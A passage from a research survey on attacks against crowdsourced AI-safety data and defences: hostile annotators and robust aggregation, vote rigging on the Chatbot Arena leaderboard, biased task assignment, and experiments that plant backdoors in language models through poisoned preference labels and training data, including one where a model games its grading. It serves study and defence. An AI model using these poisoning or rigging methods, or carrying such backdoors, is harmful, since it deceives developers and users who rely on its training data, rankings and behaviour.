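If the hostile accounts are a minority, a project may be able to find them, or reduce their influence, by examining how volunteers agree with one another. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) uses a simple version of the Dawid-Skene model in which each honest worker has a single accuracy, p. For tasks with two possible labels, it defines the worker's skill as 2p − 1, so someone who is right 85% of the time has a skill of 0.7 and someone who guesses has a skill of 0.

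For two honest workers, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals the product of their skills. Two workers with a skill of 0.7 should agree on 74.5% of items and disagree on 25.5%, a difference of 0.49. The same equation gives one worker's skill if the other's is known. If the difference is 0.56 and one worker has a skill of 0.8, the other's must be 0.7.

Hostile workers break this pattern, so comparing an honest worker with them can give a very inaccurate estimate of the honest worker's skill. The method therefore compares each worker with everyone they share tasks with, drops the highest and lowest of the resulting skill estimates, averages the rest and repeats the process. The number of estimates it drops depends on how many hostile colleagues the project team thinks a worker might have.

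If the project pairs n workers at random, the method can tolerate a hostile share of about 1 / (2 ln ln n). Ma and Olshevsky set n to 10 billion, more than the world's population, and get 16%. They conclude that any real project could tolerate about this share. But the theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, so the figure is only a rough guide for a project with 1,000 volunteers.

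The researchers also added simulated hostile workers to 17 public datasets. Their method made fewer errors than the alternatives on 16 of them, and on several large datasets it still worked when about half the workers were hostile. It was not always the best method when no workers were hostile, so using it as a precaution could reduce accuracy somewhat.

The guarantee becomes much weaker if people choose what to rate and few rate the same items. Even a few hostile accounts might then distort the result. Ma and Olshevsky suggest asking users to rate some randomly chosen items as well. A volunteer project could do the same, letting people choose most of the responses they rate and assigning the rest at random.

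Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, use the full Dawid-Skene model instead of the simple version. Their method divides annotators into two groups according to whether their agreement with others fits the model. It still needs outside information to decide which group is honest. The project can either assume the honest group is larger or name one annotator it trusts.

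They tested the method on 60 simulated annotators. It almost perfectly identified hostile annotators who gave the same wrong answer on chosen items and the correct answer on all the others. Other hostile annotators also made ordinary-looking mistakes on the items they were not attacking. When these annotators made up 30% of the total and attacked only a small share of items, the method put everyone in one group and detected none of them. Each simulated annotator labelled about 1,000 items, so detection would be even harder in the invented project, where each contributor labels 50.

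### Hostile workers who build a reputation

A hostile worker who always disagrees with the majority does well against a simple majority vote but badly against Dawid-Skene, which soon gives that worker's votes little weight. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, simulated workers who agree with the majority most of the time and vote against it on items where they can change the result. Dawid-Skene rated these workers highly reliable, so their false votes carried more weight.

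The researchers added hostile workers to three sets of real labels. In one set, smile photographs from Whitehill and colleagues with about eight labels each, nearly half of the results changed when 27% of the workers were hostile. Two hostile workers, with 250 labels each, changed more than 10% of the 2,134 results. In a set of tweets with 20 labels each, about 2% of the results changed at most, even with 27% hostile workers.

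The extra labels probably helped protect the tweets, but they can't be the whole explanation, because a third dataset with only three labels per item changed less than the smiles did. The smiles were also hard to judge, so many votes must have been close. A changed result is not always a new error, because an honest majority had already misjudged some of the photographs.

Miao and colleagues usually assumed the attacker could see every honest label. Attackers who knew fewer labels changed fewer results, although their accounts still looked reliable. A project can therefore reduce the danger by hiding all labels until a panel has finished.

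In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) found a similar weakness in numerical ratings when they tested rules that give more weight to people whose scores are usually close to the consensus. In one dataset, 38 workers had rated the emotion in short texts from −100 to 100. When 10% of the workers were hostile, the average squared change on the targeted texts was 93.69, equivalent to about ten points on the 200-point scale. The shift was modest, but the hostile workers ended up with higher weights than the honest ones.

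Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. One sorts the scores for an item into groups, takes a weighted average of each group and uses the median of those averages. The other removes the workers whose absence would change the results the most. Both reduced the damage, and removing influential workers did better. But to use that method, the project must know that an attack is under way and how many workers are hostile. The method might also remove an honest expert who often notices what others miss.

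Neither defence was reliable when many workers were hostile. When 30% of the workers in a set of temperature forecasts were hostile, the median rule had an average squared error of 14.57, equivalent to a root-mean-square error of nearly four degrees. These tests may overstate how well the defences work, because the simulated attackers had planned their attacks against the original rules. An attacker who knew about the median rule might do more damage.

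### Weaknesses of gold questions

A volunteer who builds a reputation by answering most items correctly will also pass most gold questions. Volunteers may even be able to tell which questions are gold.

Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who share information can identify gold questions, because projects have a limited supply and must reuse them. For example, if the invented project had 200 gold questions and showed ten to each volunteer, 50 people would see each gold question, while only five would see each ordinary response. The project would need 2,000 gold questions for each to be seen by as few people as an ordinary response.

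Showing gold questions in a random order or generating them by computer did not stop the attack. In an experiment with data from a commercial platform, workers who used Checco and colleagues' system for detecting gold questions spent more time on those questions, but they did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work improved. The experiment tested ordinary workers, so it is weak evidence of what somebody trying to sabotage a dataset would do with the same information.

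A project can avoid this weakness by choosing which responses to check after the volunteers have finished, so that nobody can recognise the tests while labelling. If experts checked a random 500 of the invented project's responses, they would find about four of the 86 that the Sybil accounts controlled and about 13 honest mistakes. Each volunteer would have only two or three labels in the sample, so the check would be much better at measuring the dataset's errors than at identifying who caused them.

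### What no aggregation rule can do

Suppose 600 accounts consistently label a certain kind of response "safe" and 400 label it "unsafe". The 600 might belong to honest volunteers and the 400 to a campaign to make a chatbot look dangerous, or the 600 might be Sybil accounts created to hide a real danger. If both situations produce the same labels, any rule that uses only those labels must give the same answer in both, and it will be wrong in one. Collecting more labels doesn't help if the same accounts supply most of them.

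Every method that can defeat hostile contributors therefore relies on some outside information or assumption, such as the manager's ratings, a trusted annotator or a limit on the number of hostile accounts. Provenance can help too. If 300 of the accounts that voted "safe" opened within an hour of each other, the project has good reason to investigate, although a lecturer might have asked a large class to sign up.

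Aggregation also can't help when only one person has judged an item. The project can check how reliable that person was on other items, but a patient attacker will have built up a good record. New test questions, reference answers and evaluation code usually start with a single author, so the project has nothing to compare them with until somebody else reviews them. If contributors can choose their own reviewers, an attacker with Sybil accounts can use one account to review work submitted from another.

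## Replayed attacks on votes, ratings and task assignments

In a replayed attack, researchers take judgments that a platform has already collected, add some, remove some or change who judged what, and recalculate the result without touching the live project. Miao and colleagues did this with labels for smile photographs. A replay can't show whether the platform would have accepted the altered votes, because the simulated attacker never has to log in, wait out a time limit or get past staff watching for odd behaviour.

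### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Most replays of open voting use data from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which launched in May 2023 according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. A visitor types any prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously. The visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie, then sees the models' names. A high place on the leaderboard is valuable publicity, but *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) describes a more dangerous motive for rigging it. People download highly ranked models, so an attacker could rig the ranking to spread a model that contains a backdoor.

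The site calculates its ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking players by the results of their matches:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B. If they are equal, A wins half the time, and if A leads by 100 points, it wins 64% of the time. The site picks the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between ratings matter, so a model's position depends on votes about its opponents as well as about itself.

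Suppose models A and B have never played each other, but each has played model C 100 times. A won 60 of its matches and B won 62. The formula puts A 70 points above C and B 85 points above C, so B ranks first. Somebody then adds four votes for C over B. B now has 62 wins and 42 losses against C, and its lead over C falls to 68 points, so A takes first place even though none of the added votes involved A.

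### Adding votes

An attacker who wants to help one model has to recognise its anonymous answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that, for most of the 22 models they tried, a simple classifier based on word counts could tell the target model's answers from other models' answers more than 95% of the time.

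They then used about 1.7 million recorded votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the target model appears. Moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes. Near the bottom of the table, where models have fewer votes, moving the model in 129th place up four places took only 381. But any one model appears rarely, so the attacker would have to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast those 3,127 votes.

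Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, avoided most of this waste by voting on every pair, using the indirect effect in the example above. They report that adding hundreds of votes to the 1.7 million existing ones can improve a model's ranking. In their main experiments, 20,000 added votes raised six target models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the target. The target still gained at least five places when none of the added votes included it.

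Min and colleagues count every comparison as a vote, while Huang, Nasr and colleagues count only comparisons in which the attacker spotted the target, so the two sets of figures are easy to confuse. The ten-place gain depends on the attacker always knowing which models wrote the answers. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, an attacker who had to guess gained an average of five places with the full voting records and three with only the public ratings.

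### Removing two votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. In one set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough for one version of GPT-4 to overtake another.

In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have a large effect in the Bradley-Terry model, which adjusts a rating in proportion to how surprising each result is. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, one loss lowers its rating as much as nine wins raise it.

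The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, and it is not evidence that anybody tampered with the votes. The method searched the whole set for the most influential votes, and removing two at random would probably have changed nothing. NBA team rankings have the same problem, since removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team.

The ranking from MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much more stable. Changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the experts and the better questions explain the difference. MT-bench also compared only six models, so the gaps between them may have been wider. A safety project can run the same check before it publishes a ranking, and report a tie if a few votes decide the order.

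### Honest votes on chosen prompts

Filters that look for dishonest votes can't catch every attack, because some attacks work without dishonest votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) replayed several attacks on more than 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering 55 models. Dishonest voting alone raised models by up to 20 places when the attacker could add 10,000 votes. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

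Fleisig and colleagues then added only copies of real votes, chosen by the language of the prompt. Extra votes on Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd place to 18th, because it did unusually well in Hungarian compared with its rivals. Choosing prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematical content gave gains of up to 14 places, and a cluster of creative prompts would be harder to notice than a sudden increase in Hungarian ones. A contributor to an open safety test could similarly favor one company's chatbot by submitting prompts mostly on subjects it handles well, even if every prompt was good and every label correct.

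A company could also enter extra models to raise a model's rank. Suppose every pair of models plays 100 matches. B beats A 70 times, A beats C 80 times, and B beats C 70 times. With only these three models, B leads with 140 wins to A's 110. If somebody adds ten copies of C, A leads with 910 wins to B's 840, although it still loses most of its matches with B. In the replay, ten copies of a well-chosen model raised the target by up to 15 places, though gains of one to seven were more typical.

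Combining extra models with chosen prompts produced the study's largest gain, 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten places this way. A larger dataset gives some protection, because the number of votes an attack needs grows roughly in proportion to the dataset's size. Arena's main text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes, so an attack that took 10,000 votes in the replay would take about 500,000 there.

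### Making an attack expensive

Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with the Chatbot Arena team on defences, and compared them by how much they would add to the attacker's costs:

total cost = accounts × cost per account + actions × cost per action + cost of the classifier

Without defences, the attacker needs one account and each action costs almost nothing, so the attack costs about $440, the price of building the classifier. If the site limited each account to 100 prompts, for example, moving from fifth place to first would take 2,060 accounts. Requiring a login linked to a phone number or an existing email account would make each account more expensive, but some honest visitors may behave differently or leave once they are no longer anonymous.

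The site could also ignore votes on prompts that somebody has used before. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that the attacker would then have to spend about $2.20 on each new prompt, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 prompts. That estimate may be far too high, because an attacker might not need to pay for each new prompt. Min and colleagues' classifier picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time on prompts it had never seen.

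Attackers can evade tests for suspicious voters by imitating honest ones. A statistical test could identify attackers who voted at random whenever the target model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking. To catch the latter, the site could publish slightly inaccurate ratings and look for people whose votes match the errors. Larger errors catch more attackers but also mislead everyone who uses the leaderboard. Min and colleagues found that an attacker who voted normally about 20% of the time could cut the detection rate to 20% and keep more than 85% of the gain.

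They also tried discarding any vote that went against a prediction of 70% or more. The target still rose by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the mildest version of the filter. A filter like this also discards honest votes that go against the prediction.

Fleisig and colleagues tested a defense against extra models that changes the ranking formula to give more weight to wins by strong models. It reduced the largest possible gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81. To counter chosen prompts, they suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that many Hungarian prompts would count as only one group.

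In early 2025, the Chatbot Arena team said in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. The site already had bot protection, usage limits and a system for detecting malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. The team's later public statements deal more with companies than with voters. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena responds to a separate complaint about private testing and promises to state explicitly that every company may test several versions of a model before release. Under a policy that Arena (2026) updated in April, a company that wants an early score for an unreleased model must keep it available to the site for at least 30 days. Fleisig and colleagues knew of no leaderboard that protected against extra models or chosen prompts.

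### When contributors take sides

Chatbot Arena gives every vote the same weight. This can work badly when contributors belong to opposing camps, because the larger camp always wins. In Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, contributors write short notes about misleading posts and other contributors rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

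Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, explain how the programme's algorithm finds this agreement. It models the rating that person i gives to note j as

r_ij = μ + α_i + β_j + γ_i δ_j + error

- μ is the average rating.
- α_i is how generous the person tends to be.
- β_j is the quality of the note, which is what the programme wants to know.
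- γ_i is the person's viewpoint and δ_j is the note's slant, both on a single scale from one side to the other.

The ratings form a huge table of people and notes in which most cells are empty. Matrix factorisation finds the values for each row and column that best reproduce the ratings in the filled cells. The algorithm infers each person's side from who tends to agree with whom, so nobody has to label people by side.

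Suppose that μ is 0.5, and that 80 people with a viewpoint of +0.5 call a note helpful (1) while 20 people with a viewpoint of −0.5 call it unhelpful (0). Its average rating is 0.8. But a slant of 1 explains every rating, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the estimated quality is 0. If all 100 people had called the note helpful, slant could not explain it and the quality would be 0.5. (The real algorithm also penalises large values, which changes these numbers a little.)

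New accounts are a weak point because the algorithm treats people as neutral until they have rated enough notes to reveal a viewpoint, and ratings from neutral people have the most influence on a note's estimated quality. After adjusting for viewpoint, the standard model also gives everyone equal influence, so someone who clicks at random counts as much as someone who reads carefully.

Goyal and colleagues propose replacing β_j with ρ_i β_j, where the weight ρ_i measures how closely a person's ratings follow the estimated quality of notes after the model has removed the effects of generosity and viewpoint. Everyone's weight starts at 1 and drifts towards 0 if their ratings have little to do with quality. In 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 American election, the typical person's weight hardly moved, and only the lowest 1% fell below about half.

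To test the variant, the researchers took the 172,780 people who had rated at least 50 notes and corrupted between 1,000 and 100,000 of them. A third of the corrupted raters rated purely by viewpoint, a third rated at random, and a third called everything helpful. The researchers measured how well ρ separated honest raters from corrupted ones by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen honest rater scores higher than a randomly chosen corrupted one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect; it was between 0.951 and 0.975 in all 50 trials. The corrupted raters still kept roughly half their normal weight on average.

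These people rated badly but did not coordinate. A second test used 100 groups of 10 to 80 people with similar viewpoints, who all gave the lowest rating to well-regarded notes from the other side. They kept their real rating histories, so they began with ordinary reputations. The variant reduced the squared movement of the targeted notes by 8% to 39%. With groups of 80, the targeted notes moved by about 0.57 standard deviations under the standard model and 0.48 under the variant, even though each note already had at least 200 ratings. A reputation score offers limited protection from people who behave well until they attack, as Miao and colleagues also found. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately build up a good record, and that a large enough group could shift the quality estimates on which everyone's reputation depends.

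For a safety project, requiring agreement across viewpoints would help most on politically charged responses, where one camp might otherwise outvote the other. It could do harm when only one group recognises a danger. If members of a minority flag an insult that others don't understand, the model may treat their labels as a difference in viewpoint and rate the response as harmless. The project would still need to read the responses that the dissenting group flagged.

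### Steering a result by choosing who judges what

The person who hands out the work can also influence the result, even if every contributor is honest. Suppose one volunteer in the invented project is strict about medical advice and relaxed about politics, and another is the reverse. Giving the medical responses to the first and the political ones to the second will produce more "unsafe" labels than the opposite arrangement, even though each volunteer does the same amount of work either way.

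*Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) names this attack after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. The researchers tested it on DICES, a dataset in which many people judged the safety of the same chatbot conversations. In one version, 104 people had each judged all 350 conversations, so the researchers could simulate assigning each person only a few and use the judgements that person had actually given.

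1. The organiser sees everyone's past judgments of 100 conversations and uses them to predict who would call each new conversation unsafe.
2. The organiser assigns three people to each new conversation so as to get as many "unsafe" judgments as possible. Everyone's workload, the size of each panel and its demographic make-up stay the same as under an ordinary assignment.
3. The researchers look up the chosen people's real judgments and train a small language model on them.
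4. The trained model judges conversations it has not seen, and the researchers count how many it flags as unsafe.

The results were compared with the average for six assignments that ignored past judgments. S1 and S2 are two ways of dividing the same 350 conversations into groups for prediction, training and testing. BASE and LARGER come from a bigger version of DICES.

| Design | People | Training conversations | Judgments per person | Change in share flagged unsafe (percentage points) | 95% interval |
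|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 104 | 104 | 3 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| S2 | 104 | 104 | 3 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| BASE | 144 | 144 | 3 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| LARGER | 144 | 432 | 9 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The effect was 63 points in S1 but only five in S2, which used the same people and the same collection of conversations. The size of the effect depends on which conversations the organiser has to work with, so 63 points should not be taken as typical. With a different language model, the gains were 37.0 points in S1 and 2.4 in S2.

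The result for LARGER is inconclusive because its interval includes zero. An earlier comparison with only two ordinary assignments gave a change of −5.5 points, and its interval also included zero. Part of the difficulty is that ordinary assignments also differ by chance. In LARGER, models trained on different ordinary assignments disagreed with each other on 13% of decisions. A project with only three judgments per item may get a noticeably different model by chance, even if nobody tries to influence it.

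The organiser could steer results because they knew individuals' records. When the researchers let the organiser link 100 past judgments to each person in S1 instead of 10, the share flagged as unsafe rose by 49 points. Hiding contributors' names and histories from whoever assigns the work should therefore make steering much harder, but it also prevents the organiser from sending medical questions to doctors.

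Liu and colleagues tested another remedy on a set of road videos that 48 people had rated for how hazardous they looked. Steering the assignments to raise ratings, and then to lower them, produced two models whose average ratings differed by 7.0 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then set half of the assignments by a public rule that ignored past judgments, and let the organiser choose only the rest. This reduced the gap to 2.8 points without requiring extra ratings. With a second type of image model, the gap fell from 9.0 to 3.5 points.

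They also tried quotas that fixed how many items of each kind a person would judge. These narrowed the gap by about two points on the road videos but had no clear benefit on the chatbot conversations, where the groups of similar content may not have matched the subjects people disagreed on. Random assignment, which also limits what Sybil accounts can control, is simpler and does not depend on choosing the right groups. A project could publish the assignment rule and its random seed before labeling starts so that outsiders can check the assignments.

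### Which defences a replay can test

A replay is a fair test of a defence that changes how a project assigns work or combines judgments. Fixing half of the assignments has the best support, because the simulated organiser knew the rule and attacked as effectively as it allowed. There is good evidence that reputation weights work against careless and openly partisan raters, but much weaker evidence that they work against coordinated groups. Filters for suspicious voters or improbable votes did worst once the attacker adapted to them.

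Replaying an attack on recorded votes cannot test logins, CAPTCHAs or limits on each account, because these measures work by keeping bad votes from being recorded. The support for them consists of estimates of what an attack would cost, which depend on guesses about the price of an account and how often the site would catch an attacker's account. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try to change a live ranking. The other voting studies also used recorded data.

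A platform could run the missing test itself by hiring people to cast fake votes on the live site, keeping those votes out of the published ranking and counting how many got past its safeguards. If one in ten did, the attacker who needed 3,127 votes in the replay would have to cast about 31,000, and the platform could judge whether anyone would find that worthwhile.

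## Training experiments with deliberately poisoned contributions

Poisoned data affects a model only when somebody trains on it, whereas a false vote can distort a ranking as soon as the site recalculates it. Researchers who study data poisoning therefore have to train models themselves.

### Comparing a poisoned model with a clean one

The experimenters train two copies of the same model with the same settings, one on clean data and the other on data that includes a known number of poisoned items. They test both copies on inputs that contain the trigger, because a clean model can misbehave too. In one experiment described below, the untampered model chose a false news headline 34% of the time.

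Researchers also test the poisoned copy on ordinary inputs, where an attacker wants it to do as well as the clean copy to avoid suspicion. Some teams add inputs that contain something similar to the trigger, to find out how precisely the model has learned it.

A simplified model shows how a backdoor can leave ordinary performance intact. Imagine a chatbot that decides whether to comply with a request by calculating a score:

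score = w·x + v·t

Here x stands for the ordinary features of the request and w for their weights. The value of t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not, and v is the weight on the trigger. Each training example changes v in proportion to t, so clean examples don't change it, however many there are. Every poisoned example pushes v in the same direction. On an ordinary request, v·t is zero no matter how large v is, so the chatbot's behaviour stays the same.

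A real language model has no separate weight for the trigger, so training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, and a backdoor can affect behaviour even when the trigger is absent. But the simplified version correctly predicts that poisoned models often score normally on standard tests, and that mixing in more clean data often fails to weaken the poison.

### Poisoned preference labels

During reinforcement learning, a reward model trained on preference labels scores a chatbot's responses, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

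In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tampered with a public set of about 42,500 labels in which people had chosen the less harmful of two responses. They added a trigger to some prompts and swapped the labels for those prompts, so that the more harmful response was marked as better. A reward model trained on clean labels scored the safer response higher in 73% of test pairs. With 0.5% of the labels (212) poisoned, the figure was 42.5% for prompts with the trigger and 74.5% for prompts without it.

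Corrupting the chatbot itself took about ten times as many labels. It began to give harmful responses to the trigger only when about 5% were poisoned, or 3% if the attacker targeted a single harmful subject or the training went over the data twice. Reinforcement learning makes the attack harder because the attacker cannot choose what the chatbot writes during training, and Rando and Tramèr suspect that the method also copes well with bad labels because honest people disagree so often.

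Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the same person wrote a prompt and judged the responses to it. They suggest giving these jobs to different people. The invented project already does something similar, because its volunteers judge prompts they did not write and a panel of five decides each label. With random assignment, 100 Sybil accounts would control about 0.9% of the responses, which is more than the 0.5% that corrupted the reward model. But the attacker would also need the trigger to be in the prompts those accounts judge.

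*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker with an ordinary user's access, who could write prompts and vote replies up or down but could not write the replies. The attacker supplied 200 of 2,000 feedback records and voted for replies that contained a false claim or insecure code. The attack used no trigger because the attacker wanted to change the model's replies to all users.

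On questions with two options, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack, up from 5% before poisoning. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the results near 50% may mean that the model had become unsure rather than adopted the claim. When the researchers asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model still gave its original answers, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 records were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 of 10,000 records poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time.

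The insecure code was a more serious result, because the model produced it in 60% of open programming tasks after only 200 poisoned records. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to make it accept a new fact. The training method also mattered. When they repeated the invented-animal test with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, the poisoned answer appeared in about 11% of two-option questions and 5% of open ones.

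Developers usually train a chatbot on example answers before they train it on preferences, and an attacker might poison both stages. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, using four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They first poisoned 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that taught the models to refuse harmful requests. This created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but clean preference training reduced its success rate to nearly zero.

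The backdoor was dormant, although this appeared to have removed it, and a small amount of poisoned data in the second stage reactivated it. An attacker who poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) and up to 1% of the preference pairs could reach nearly 100% success under DPO. Without the poisoned refusal examples, this took 2% of the pairs. Under reinforcement learning, poisoning even 5% of the preference labels had little effect unless the first-stage data was also poisoned.

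That last result seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr, who succeeded with 5%. Their main experiments also used poisoned data in the first stage, which may explain the difference, although they report that the attack works without it. A project that supplies data for both stages should at least check the two sets together. OpenAssistant's volunteers, for example, both wrote conversations and ranked replies, so one group of accounts could have contributed to both stages.

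### Count or percentage

Researchers used to describe poisoning mainly by the percentage of the data an attacker controls. By that measure, large models should be hard to attack, because even 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

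The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack.

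The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the poisoned share was about 20 times smaller.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised dataset, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They summarised the results with a fitted formula:

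attack success = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

Here n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, reaching 70% success takes about 23 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 27 in a dataset of 100,000. Other formulas would fit the same data, so this one should not be used outside the range they tested. In a separate experiment, they taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages after a trigger. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

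The number of poisoned examples an attack requires depends on how the developer trains the model. With 1,000 examples, changing only the size of each training step changed the number required for GPT-3.5 from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also matters. When the researchers put all the poisoned examples at the start of the Llama training and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the attack success rate fell almost to zero.

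Producing gibberish and switching languages are also simple behaviours that do little harm. Anthropic cautions in its public account of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The researchers did not put the models poisoned with 250 documents through the full training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In smaller tests, a brief round of corrective training removed most or all of a language-switching backdoor, but the corrective examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, so whoever wrote them had to know what it was. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that a much more harmful backdoor can survive later training on clean data, and that it worked more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

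Rando and Tramèr saw signs that the share of poisoned labels can matter more than the number the model sees. Their backdoor was weaker when they trained twice with 3% of the labels poisoned than when they trained once with 5% poisoned.

If an attack needs only a roughly constant number of poisoned items, a quality target stated as a percentage gives weaker protection as the dataset grows. The table is based on an assumed attack size of 100 poisoned items.

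| Items in dataset | Bad items allowed by a 99% target | Share made up by 100 poisoned items | Random checks for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | about 300 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

A project with a million items could comfortably meet its target and still contain enough poison for 100 attacks. An expert-verified sample of 500 items would have only about a 5% chance of including any item from a single attack, and the expert would still have to recognise it as poison.

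A percentage is still a reasonable target for honest errors. If 1% of the labels are honest mistakes on unrelated subjects, their effects on a model vary and partly cancel out, whereas the same number of poisoned items all train the model toward the same behavior. A project could therefore report its overall error rate and separately limit how many items any one contributor or group of linked accounts can add.

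### When clean data makes the poison work

The 250-document study suggests that mixing clean data with the poison gives little protection. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that it can make matters worse. In their main experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that all contained a trigger. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's habits from data like this.

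The copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written without the German instruction, in response to prompts without the trigger. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts with the trigger and to none without it. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone did not produce this behavior.

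They also kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was zero when no lists were poisoned, 59% when 30% were, and zero again when all were.

Adding clean data also strengthened attacks that did not rely on hidden signals in numbers. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 600 examples that used outdated bird names, which can make a model talk as if it were living in the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples with current names raised the rate of 19th-century answers to prompts with the trigger from 8% to 72%. In a small image classifier, adding 9,000 clean pictures to 500 poisoned ones raised the attack success rate on new kinds of picture from 10% to 61%.

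Poisoning had a smaller effect in the test of harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading when instructed to. After training on those examples alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the same instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the training examples were clean, the rate was 15.7% under that instruction but only 4.5% under an ordinary one.

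The likely explanation is that clean examples help the model work out what the poisoned ones have in common. A model trained only on poisoned lists can connect German with either the task or the trigger. Clean lists rule out the task because they include it without the trigger or the German.

Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple regression model, in which L is the share of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present:

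L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

- n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
- q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical apart from the trigger).
- a and c describe how strongly the training resists connecting the behaviour with the task and with the trigger. The resistance is much greater for the trigger, because it is a small part of the prompt.

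The paper's illustrative values are 50 for a and 1,500 for c. With those values and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03 however many are added.

The experiments followed this pattern fairly well. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions brought the German answers back to zero. Even with 100,000 clean lists, the main model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour. But the formula cannot explain why a second model learned it from poisoned lists alone once there were 50,000 of them.

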